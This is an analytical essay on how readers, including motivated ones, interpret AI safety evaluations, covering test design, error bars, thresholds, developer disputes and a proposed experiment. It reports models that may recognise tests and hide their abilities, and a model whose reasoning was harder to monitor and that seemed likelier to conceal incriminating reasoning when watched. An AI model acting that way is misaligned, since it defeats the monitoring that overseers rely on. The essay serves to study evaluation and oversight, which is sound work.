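| Whether the test measures the harm | "Passing a biology quiz is a long way from making a weapon." | "Refusing crude requests is no sign that it can resist experts." |
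| Where the danger threshold lies | "The threshold is so low that a search engine would cross it." | "A model just below the threshold could still do great damage." |

Each of these arguments is sometimes correct. Evaluators call the work of getting a model to do its best "elicitation". Poor elicitation can hide a model's abilities, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union. But evaluators can also tune their methods so closely to one test that the score misrepresents what the model can do elsewhere.

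Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, describe a case where the test format hid an improvement. OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, the same as the earlier o1. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one answer from a list. SecureBio, which created the test, later used a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report could have done every calculation correctly and still concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at troubleshooting virology lab work.

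A model's reported scores can vary a lot even on a familiar test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) found that three organisations reported scores between 84.7% and 98.9% for GPT-5 on the same mathematics test. Differences in how they ran the test probably explain much of the gap.

To check whether a failed attack on a model is reassuring, Kaur proposes trying the same attack on a model that definitely has the dangerous ability. Suppose a team's attacks succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. A failure against a new model then favours safety by 9 to 1. If the attacks succeeded against 85% of safe models instead, a failure would favour safety by only 1.5 to 1, so a high success rate against dangerous models is not enough to make a failure informative. Kaur writes that developers often build suitable comparison models but almost never publish the success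 rate against them.

A model that recognises a test may deliberately hide its abilities, as Kaur also notes, and even a small chance of this can outweigh a lot of data. If a model's true violation rate is 1%, it has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a violation. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that such a model would spot the test and behave perfectly throughout. Its chance of a clean result rises to:

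0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24

The evidence favoring a model that never breaks the rules over one that breaks them 1% of the time falls from about 20 to 1 to about 4 to 1, and running more of the same test could never raise it above 5 to 1. For a reader who instead thinks the chance of recognition is 50%, the evidence is less than 2 to 1. Few people could defend either estimate of that chance with much confidence, so a reader's wishes can easily influence the conclusion.

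No result can reassure a reader who treats every clean result as deception and every violation as proof of danger. A reader who dismisses every violation as play-acting makes a similar mistake, since no result could worry them. It would help both readers to check whether the behaviour changes when the scenario becomes more realistic.

A model that saw a test's questions in training may score higher than it would on new ones. This is a good reason to doubt that the model can solve unfamiliar problems, but a weaker reason to call it harmless, because a model that has memorised the right answer to a dangerous question can still give it to a user. Keeping the questions secret reduces the problem. In July 2026 NIST started testing models on data that their developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

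Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether a test measures the right thing. Reed and his co-authors cite a private 33-question test of bioweapons knowledge in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic did not publish a sample question, so readers could not tell whether the test required planning or just recalling facts.

Doubts about what a test measures are often justified. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced tests for language models. Only 53% of the articles offered evidence that the test measured what it was supposed to, and fewer than 10% of the tests used complete real-world tasks. A critic can therefore raise this objection to almost any result, which makes it especially easy to raise only against unwelcome ones.

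Kaur's comparison of test prompts with real ones shows how such an objection can go too far. The prompts in two well-known safety tests resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 messages from real users. This is evidence that the tests do not represent ordinary use. But attackers matter most for catastrophic risk, and Kaur points out that their prompts may look much more like the tests.

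The software around a model also affects its evaluation results. A developer may test a model by sending it single questions and then sell it as part of an agent that works in many steps. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) proposes that developers publish a separate safety rate for each setup, which model cards currently leave out.

Thresholds are harder to dispute on technical grounds because they involve a judgement about acceptable risk. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that every developer policy it studied used capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that require extra precautions. But a policy can describe a threshold in words that leave room for argument. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* recommended that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

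The choice of comparison can also make a result look ordinary or alarming. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's chemistry and biology scores with those of earlier Gemini models, which made the new model look somewhat better. When Reed's team added human experts' scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead on three of the six tests and roughly level on the others, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

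Raising these objections takes technical knowledge, so skilled readers have more of them to choose from. Numeracy could therefore widen the gap in a way that Kahan's task did not allow. The failed replications tested whether numerate people stop at a convenient wrong answer, so they are much weaker evidence about whether such people choose convenient criticisms. Skill might also narrow the gap, because a reader who understands why 300 clean runs are weak evidence about rare harms should see that this applies to a favourite model too.

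### How often reports include error bars

Error bars would make it harder to overstate a small difference, though they would not settle these arguments. Most published results lack them. Of the 445 articles from 2018 to 2024 that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) examined 28 sets of results from evaluations of hiring systems and found that 21 had no measure of uncertainty.

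Public databases often omit sample sizes too. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) collects more than 200,000 results in 31 formats from leaderboards, papers and testing software. On average across the formats, only 30% of results include the number of samples behind an uncertainty estimate.

These figures mostly describe academic tests and leaderboards. The evidence on developers' own safety reports comes from a few documents. Reed and colleagues examined three from spring 2025, covering OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed at the time. All three included a version of the virology test. Only Google's report gave labelled confidence intervals for it, but that report left out the human scores that the other two included. Developers may have improved their reports since then, and Reed's team had the impression that reports were becoming more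 detailed.

Kaur looked at nine public documents about leading models and found only one harm rate reported with exact numbers of violations and trials. It comes from Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model, which gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. That implies a rate between 0.3% and 3.1% of prompts. But Anthropic collected five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so nobody outside the company can calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users would experience.

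Missing details also make it harder to check a suspicious result by repeating the test. In Reuel and colleagues' database, 96.5% of results lacked at least one setting that another team would need, such as the maximum length of the model's answers. For the 180 pairs of models and tests where both the developer and an outside organisation had reported results, the outside organisations supplied about 17% of the basic settings on average and the developers supplied none. These gaps let readers assume that the set-up was fair or flattering, depending on their existing views, but they don't show that developers were hiding anything.

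### Thresholds fixed in advance

*MERCI Cards* (2026) gives a frank example of why thresholds, like analysis plans, are best fixed in advance. Under the framework, evaluators should set minimum scores before testing, but the team had not done so when it tested its own system for writing reports on statistical findings. If the team had required at least 0.80 on every measure, the system would have failed on two. Anyone choosing a minimum after seeing the scores would have known which values let the system pass. The team recorded no release.

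Nobody seems to have counted how often AI evaluators set such thresholds in advance, but the available evidence suggests they rarely do. None of the three developers' reports from spring 2025 specified what results would have overturned its conclusions. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but did not explain how the results would combine into an overall judgement. OpenAI used indicative thresholds internally.

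Reuel and colleagues found no link to a preregistered plan for any of the 635 tests in their database. However, their own project created the field for such links, and some researchers may have registered plans that the database does not capture. A few recent studies do separate planned from unplanned analyses. *No Task Fails Every Time* reports its planned tests separately from a later set that the researchers had labelled as exploratory in advance. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, followed a preregistered protocol and lists its departures from that protocol.

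Governments have begun to set expectations for evaluators. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, advises them to report uncertainty, limitations and possible sources of error. When NIST released draft guidance for comment in January 2026, it wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". Guidance from NAAIMES six months later explains how to choose and run tests but not how to interpret the results.

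A fixed threshold can be badly chosen, and new evidence can justify changing it. Reed and colleagues accept that developers may have sound reasons to weigh all the evidence together instead of following a rigid rule. They suggest that developers publish in advance an indicative set of results that would signal a substantially higher risk, but stay free to revise their interpretation. Readers could then see if a developer changed its standard after seeing the results and ask for the reason.

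## What is known about people who read AI evaluations

Nobody seems to have repeated Kahan's experiment with AI evaluation results. A brief search of preprints found no study that tested whether developers, regulators, researchers or the public misread such results when they are unwelcome, though one may exist. The evidence about these readers comes from surveys, forecasting records and public disputes.

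*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports the nearest experiment, which tested how people use an AI's advice. Participants gave an estimate, saw an AI's recommendation and could then revise their estimate. Some also received information about how accurate the AI had been. Those who did understood its record somewhat better, but moved towards its recommendations about as much as the other participants. The task gave participants no obvious reason to want the AI to be right or wrong, so the results provide little evidence about motivated reasoning.

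### Knowledge and professional identity

Kahan's theory applies only where a person's answer signals which group they belong to. For people who read AI evaluations at work, these groups are probably professional. A researcher at a safety organisation may lose standing by calling an alarming result trivial, as may an engineer at an AI company who calls a reassuring result worthless. A partisan split would matter more for how voters and politicians read the same results.

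Experts' opinions about AI risk are correlated with how well they know AI safety concepts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, asked about "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems on work that people cannot easily check). Among experts familiar with the term, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off the AI", compared with 41% of those less familiar with it.

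The survey also measured experts' familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Experts who knew this idea were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. The correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers.

Learning about these ideas may have changed the experts' minds. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and anyone who spends time among safety researchers will pick up both their vocabulary and their opinions. Knowing the term "scalable oversight" therefore partly reflects knowledge and partly reflects group membership. To separate the two, a survey would have to compare equally knowledgeable people who work in different places.

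### Forecasts by people with different stakes

Unlike opinions about risk, forecasts eventually turn out right or wrong. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

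| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
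| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Company leaders gain from optimism, because it attracts investors and staff, and they did err in that direction. Superforecasters and the public had less to gain from any particular answer, yet they made the largest errors. The assumption that things change slowly seems to have caused more error here than wishful thinking. Company leaders also knew about unreleased models, which may explain their better record.

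Todd made some of these mistakes too. He had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. When he made his forecasts, he had already published an argument that AI might match human abilities by 2030, and critics had accused him of believing company hype. His error went against his own argument, so it probably didn't come from a wish to be proved right.

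That history also gives Todd a stake in the scoring, since the conclusion that nearly everyone was too cautious supports what he wrote in 2025. He reports his own misses, which counts in his favour, but he chose which forecasts to include. The research group Epoch AI surveyed forecasts for 2025 and found them less overcautious. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. For a test of simple computer tasks, the figures were 60% and 72.6%. The median forecast was as much as 20 points too low only on a hacking test. The two assessments are compatible, because FrontierMath scores rose well above the forecasts mainly in 2026.

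Forecasters on both sides of the debate also tend to be overconfident. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked his readers for ranges that they were 90% confident would contain the answer. On one question, about how AI would rank in a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half could be right, even though anyone could have been certain of including the answer by giving "0 to 100". He found the same overconfidence on every question.

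### How much AI speeds up its users

Programmers can misjudge how much AI tools speed up their work. In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, 16 experienced open-source programmers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. Beforehand, they expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had cut it by 20%, but they had taken 19% longer with it. Economists and machine-learning researchers whom METR consulted made the same kind of mistake, predicting savings of nearly 40%.

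One of the programmers argued online that anyone still citing the result three months later would be making a mistake. A reader replied that this sounded like searching for reasons to dismiss the study. The programmer answered that they were objecting to misinterpretations of the study, not to its result. Nobody could tell from this exchange whether the programmer was being defensive or careful, and the objection could be good even if the programmer had a motive to find one.

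METR's next trial understated how useful AI was because some programmers held back tasks they were unwilling to do without it (METR, 2026). One described avoiding work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

Suppose a programmer has five tasks that each take 10 hours by hand and 9 with AI, and five that each take 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. Over all ten tasks, AI cuts the work from 150 hours to 55, a speed-up of 2.7 times. If the programmer submits only the first five tasks to the trial, the measured speed-up will be 1.1 times.

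Asking people directly avoids that problem but brings back the first one. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers and asked separately how much AI had increased their speed and how much it had increased the value of their work. It called surveys "flawed but useful", and the main flaw it identified was that people struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities.

Estimates of how much AI has raised the productivity of Anthropic's own staff vary widely. In an online discussion of the company's apparent claim that they had become four times as productive, one participant tentatively guessed a speed-up of about 1.55 times. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, he calculated that AI had more than doubled researchers'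 total output. He notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from the pace of progress to how much better methods must have contributed. If AI has doubled the rate at which a company's models improve, the whole increase has to come from better methods, because AI did not speed up the contribution from training with more computing power. If methods and computing power each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, doubling the total from two units to four requires three units from methods, three times as many as before.

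Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then:

progress in methods = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

Without extra computing power, tripling progress in methods takes 3² = 9 times as much labour. Cotra puts the figure at roughly 10 times, after allowing for some other assumptions and for discoveries becoming harder to make. This is close to the twelvefold speed-up Anthropic's staff have informally reported.

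The match supports the staff's figure less than it seems to. If labour matters twice as much as computing power, the same calculation gives about 5 instead of 9, and if labour matters half as much, the result is 27. Cotra acknowledges that the true figure could be much higher or lower. A reader who thinks the staff are exaggerating and one who believes them could both find reasonable assumptions to support their view.

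### Whether AI had doubled Anthropic's pace of progress

The most closely documented dispute over such figures concerns a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects a year of progress at twice the earlier pace, and AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase.

METR criticised Anthropic's August report for describing the speed-up as less than 2 rather than roughly 2. Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Although "less than 2" matched Anthropic's best estimate, someone deciding whether to worry would want to know how close that estimate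 was to the threshold.

METR also made its own measurement of how fast Anthropic's models are improving, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. On an index combining many benchmarks, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

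If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a ratio scale, an estimate of 1.9 with that interval leaves roughly a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. "Probably below 2" and "about 2" are therefore both accurate descriptions. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models, which gives a sceptical reader a third figure to choose. METR suggested that the estimate may have fallen because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

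Colleagues at METR, the evaluator, evidently reached different conclusions about similar evidence. Cotra, who works there but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed it by 15 July. Cotra was writing in November, so both views could be right.

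Prior beliefs explain some of the reactions. Cotra called the assessment the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, changed his views only slightly because he already expected this result. He was surprised that METR's team had not expected much acceleration. METR reported something its staff had not anticipated, which is mild evidence against the idea that they found what they were looking for.

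Anthropic's account to investors changed during this period, as the company prepared to sell shares to the public. On 26 October, it warned in its filing that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened before. On 10 November, five days after METR published, it said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not appear to meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

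It is hard to say which answer Anthropic would have welcomed. Meeting the threshold brings extra work under the company's policy, such as recording critical development activity, and draws attention to danger. But investors can also take it as a sign that the company's research is moving very fast, and disclosing a risk early can protect a company from lawsuits. Kahan and colleagues could use a person's politics to infer which table they would like, but there is no equally simple clue to what Anthropic wanted. Without knowing what its managers hoped for, nobody can call either the August wording or the November announcement motivated.

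Outsiders also lack much of the evidence. METR's list of material it could not publish includes forecasts for future models, and Anthropic's determination relies partly on those forecasts. The filing omits the models' names and how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them.

### How big a leap Claude Mythos Preview was

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described a "leap" in the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking tests and had been released without causing a catastrophe.

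Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

Much of the disagreement came from people looking at different numbers. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave to its partners in April was much stronger. Several of the older tests were also too easy to separate the models. On one of them, about 5% of the problems were described too vaguely to solve reliably, so Epoch AI treated 95% as the highest possible score. Two models that score close to that limit look equal, no matter how much they differ on harder work.

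These sceptics had read their numbers correctly. Motivated reasoning could still have affected which numbers people looked for, or how soon they stopped looking, but the public record does not show how anyone searched.

Epoch AI found weaker evidence for the other half of Anthropic's claim, that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws made public was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. The increase began when the model arrived, which believers could cite as support, but Project Glasswing also included up to $100 million in credits for using the model. May's total was 3.6 times the 2025 average, and if organisations also spent 3.6 times as much on looking for flaws, an older model might have found just as many.

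Users gave mixed reports. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged Mythos Preview to be as good as elite security researchers. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools had. Curl was a hard test, because other AI tools had already searched its code and may have left little to find.

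Two accounts of one government evaluation show how emphasis can differ without any error. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on short hacking puzzles and on long simulated attacks. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on the puzzles, "significant improvement" on the long attacks, and a "step up" over earlier models. The journalist Tom Quinn also reported the step up, but stressed that the model struggled more with complex attacks than with isolated tasks and that "the jury is still out" on how serious the threat was.

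The institute was comparing the model with its predecessors, and Quinn was comparing it with what a real attack on a well-defended target would require. Mythos Preview later made a clear advance on one of the institute's simulated attacks but still failed 70% of the time. According to Epoch AI, it completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model completed it.

Other readers had formed an opinion before most of this evidence existed. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes someone who had not yet read all the write-ups but thought the announcement "smells overhyped". The main complaint, reasonable at the time, was that outsiders could not test the model. Mowshowitz headed one part of his review, *Claude Mythos #3*, "Everything Reinforces My Existing Predictions And Policy Preferences", perhaps as a joke at his own expense.

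Some commentators questioned their own views. The podcast host Rob Wiblin published a video about Mythos within days of the model's announcement, and critics called the video alarmist. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he put the chance that the critics were right at 50/50.

### A better-behaved model that is harder to monitor

In September 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as the world's "most intelligent and aligned". An aligned model acts as its developers and users intend. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra deceived users much less than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did and made fewer misleading claims about its own abilities.

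Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor that text for signs of bad intentions. The same announcement reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests that told the models to evade monitoring. OpenAI said this was because the new model controls its written reasoning better on simple tasks and needs fewer written steps. OpenAI also said that it took the decline seriously, and that the model still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning that complex tasks require.

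The news site Transformer wrote that this result "should make you a bit queasy". It reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had found that the model could solve, without writing out its reasoning, mathematics problems that would take a human expert about half an hour. The model also seemed more likely to hide incriminating reasoning when it suspected someone was watching. This matters because OpenAI lists monitoring the model's reasoning among its safeguards.

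When monitors catch less misbehaviour, the model may be misbehaving less or the monitors may be missing more. In an invented example, monitors catch an old model misbehaving in 4% of tasks and a new one in 2%. If they catch 80% of the old model's misbehaviour but only 40% of the new one's, both models misbehave in 5% of tasks. OpenAI did not report that its monitors had become this much worse, and not all of its tests depend on reading a model's reasoning. But a reader needs both the rate of detected misbehaviour and the share that monitors catch to know how much the model has improved, and someone who favours one conclusion can quote only the figure that supports it.

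Some critics argued that a model only pretending to be aligned could pass many of OpenAI's tests. This objection applies to the older model's results too, so on its own it does not show that the new model is worse.

Readers may have seen different versions of a report. OpenAI later corrected the new model's scores on a health test after finding a mistake in how it had set up the test, and removed a chart "to reduce confusion". Two careful readers could disagree about those results because one read the first version and the other read the corrected one.

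### The terms on which outsiders see the evidence

In all three disputes, the developer knew things that its critics did not. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders would struggle to check companies' safety claims anyway, because companies do not state them in a standard form that evidence could clearly confirm or refute. It is also hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or just better at safety tests.

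One response is to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said some relevant information was too dangerous or too commercially sensitive to publish, so evaluators would examine it and share their conclusions. It also said evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially.

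METR's published work on Anthropic in 2026 shows how the terms have varied.

| METR's work | Anthropic's rights over the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the February risk report | Could veto publication | Did not use the veto |
| Evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 | Could review and edit | METR approved the final text |
| Review of misalignment risks | Could veto or redact | No redactions |
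| Assessment of research speed | Could redact non-public information | Redacted most of the key evidence |

METR (2026) based its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly on what Anthropic provided, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It added a few tests of its own over ten working days. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal report. They made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but did not change their conclusions.

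Anthropic removed the most evidence from the assessment for which METR had the most access, probably because METR had seen far more confidential material rather than because Anthropic disliked the conclusions. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say which of them depended on redacted evidence. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment for the work, although Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyse data.

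An evaluator that refuses payment from a company still needs the company's cooperation for its next assessment, and people who work alongside a company's staff for weeks may come to see things their way. The forensic experts in Murrie's study gave different scores after meeting a lawyer for only 15 minutes. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and still said that Anthropic's public report had understated the acceleration. Any such loyalty did not stop them from criticising the company, though it could have softened the criticism without anyone noticing.

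OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but said the arrangement fell short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a different commitment, an accord that companies signed at the White House, and Mowshowitz thought they plausibly did.

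Redaction also limits how much numeracy can help a reader. A reader who has the counts behind a result can recalculate the rates and the margin of error. If the counts are redacted and only the evaluator's conclusion remains, the reader has to decide whether to trust the evaluator. Numeracy helps little with that decision, and highly numerate readers may be as inclined as anyone else to trust evaluators who usually agree with them.

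## An experiment that would test it on AI evaluation reports

People in the same job can want different results from an AI evaluation, so a person's job is a less reliable sign of what they want than their politics was in Kahan's experiment. Researchers would need to ask participants in one session what results they expect and want, then show them results in a second session at least two weeks later.

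### Participants, wishes and expectations

The participants would be developers' staff, regulators, independent researchers and a sample of the general public. In the first session they would consider six claims, such as that a certain safeguard makes AI agents break fewer rules, or that outside testing before release prevents accidents. For each claim they would answer two questions:

- How likely is this to be true, from 0 to 100%?
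- How pleased or disappointed would you be to learn that it is true, from −5 to +5?

Participants would also say who employs them, whether they own shares in an AI company, and whether they have taken a public position on the claim. Unrelated questions would help hide the experiment's purpose.

People's answers about what they wish and what they expect will often be correlated. If the correlation is 0.7, estimating the effect of wishes takes about twice as many people (1/(1 − 0.7²)) as it would if the two were unrelated. At 0.3, it takes only 10% more. AI may be a better subject than gun control because many people who doubt that a safeguard works still hope that it does. But if everyone hopes the safeguard works, the table they want to see is always the one showing that it does, and they may find that table easier to read or believe for other reasons. A pilot study should therefore look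 for claims on which people want different answers.

People with different stakes also differ in other ways. The forensic experiment avoided this problem by randomly assigning experts to a side. Researchers could do the same with some of the general sample, telling half that they will later argue for releasing a model and half that they will argue against it. Ten minutes in an assigned role would create a weaker stake than a career does, but any difference between the halves would have to come from the assignment.

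### The results they would read

In the second session, each participant would read short reports of fictional studies, and a computer would randomly choose the direction of each result. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* reversed a result by swapping the table's rows, which leaves the numbers unchanged, and the same method would work here.

The general sample could read the relabelled gun-control table, but many specialists would find it too easy. They need a table that misleads people who know to compare rates. In this invented example, each cell shows how many runs broke a rule.

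| Tasks | With the safeguard | Without the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5 of 100 | 25 of 250 |
| Hard | 80 of 200 | 25 of 50 |
| All | 85 of 300 | 50 of 300 |

Across all tasks, agents broke the rules in 28% of runs with the safeguard and 17% without it. But the testers used the safeguard mostly on hard tasks. On easy tasks the rates were 5% with it and 10% without it, and on hard tasks they were 40% and 50%, so the safeguard helped on both. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. A specialist who dislikes the safeguard could calculate the overall rates correctly and never compare the rates within each difficulty level.

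Participants would choose between the statement that agents break the rules less often with the safeguard on equally hard tasks and the statement that they break them more often. Both statements compare the two groups, unlike those in the experiments on mask mandates and the minimum wage. The obvious answer should be right in some of the tables, because otherwise participants who read several would learn to reverse their first impression.

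The neutral version could use the same numbers to describe whether a new type of cable reduces dropped connections in a data centre. Each person's answers about the cable would be sorted into the same categories as their answers about the safeguard, so someone who wants the safeguard to work would count as "welcoming" a cable that works. As with the skin cream, a gap between the categories for the cable would mean that something other than the stake is affecting the answers.

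Participants could easily give the table to an AI model, so specialists should take part in supervised sessions, in person or by video. For the general sample, researchers should use a panel recruited by random selection, as Stagnaro and colleagues did. Mercer (2026) reports in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* that no single method reliably solves the problem of fake participants in polls that anyone can join.

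### A numeracy test for specialists

The numeracy test belongs in the first session, because people in the mask-mandate experiment read the table better when they had just taken one. To separate specialists, researchers could write about 40 hard questions, try them on 150 specialists, and keep the 15 or so that between 30% and 70% of them get right. Here is one possible question:

*A scanner flags 90% of faulty parts and 2% of sound ones. One part in 500 is faulty. What share of the flagged parts are faulty?*

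The correct answer is about 8%, not the tempting 90%, because sound parts are so much more common than defective ones. The questions should not be about AI, since experts' knowledge of AI safety is linked to their opinions about it. Specialists and the general sample should also share a few easier questions, so that researchers can put everyone's scores on one scale.

### Reading, believing and objecting

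The first outcome is whether participants choose the correct statement. They would all earn a small payment for a right answer, so they would have less reason to choose a statement they do not believe.

The researchers would then show everyone the correct comparison, so that a misreading could not affect the rest of the session, and ask again how likely the claim is to be true. Suppose two groups both start at 40%, and one moves to 55% after a welcome result while the other moves to 35% after an unwelcome one. The welcome result multiplied the first group's odds by 1.8, but the unwelcome result divided the second group's odds by only 1.2, although the two tables gave equally strong evidence. To allow for prior beliefs, the analysis should compare people who gave the same starting probability but had different wishes.

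Finally, participants would list any weaknesses in the study. The researchers would deliberately include a few real flaws that are equally serious whichever way the result came out. For instance, the people who judged whether a run broke a rule might have known which runs used the safeguard. Two raters would score each objection as wrong, minor or serious, without knowing the study's result or who wrote the objection.

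Numerate people will probably raise better objections to every study simply because they are more skilled. Motivated numeracy would show up as a wider gap between their objections to unwelcome and welcome results than less numerate people have. For example, numerate readers might find 3 flaws in an unwelcome study and 1.5 in a welcome one, a gap of 1.5, while less numerate readers find 1.5 and 1, a gap of 0.5. The gun-control experiment could not detect this kind of motivated numeracy.

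### How many people it would take

The quantity to estimate is *d*, the difference between the more and less numerate groups' gaps. Splitting participants at the median numeracy score and by whether the result is welcome gives four cells. For an 80% chance of detecting *d* at the 5% significance level, each cell needs:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4*σ*² / *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The formula multiplies by 4 because *d* combines four averages, each with its own sampling error. *σ*² is the variance of the outcome, which for a right-or-wrong answer is *p*(1 − *p*), or 0.25 when half the people are right. For a *d* of 20 points, *n* is 7.85 × 4 × 0.25 / 0.2², or about 196.

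| Difference to detect | Cells | People per cell | People in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points between the gaps | 4 | 196 | 784 |
| 10 points between the gaps | 4 | 785 | about 3,100 |
| 20 points more than on the neutral topic | 8 | 392 | about 3,100 |
| One objection between the gaps | 4 | 71 | about 280 |

The last row is based on an assumed standard deviation of 1.5 for the number of objections. If that is roughly right, studying objections requires fewer participants than studying the other outcomes, though scoring them takes more work.

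The original estimate of a 20-point difference looks too high to use in planning the study. If the average gap is 9.3 points, as in the national sample, the more and less numerate halves could differ by 20 points only if their gaps were about 19 and −1 points. A 10-point difference would need gaps of about 14 and 4, which is more plausible. If a study of 784 people found no clear difference, that would also be little evidence that none exists, because the margin of error would be 14 points either way. With 3,100 people, the margin would be 7 points.

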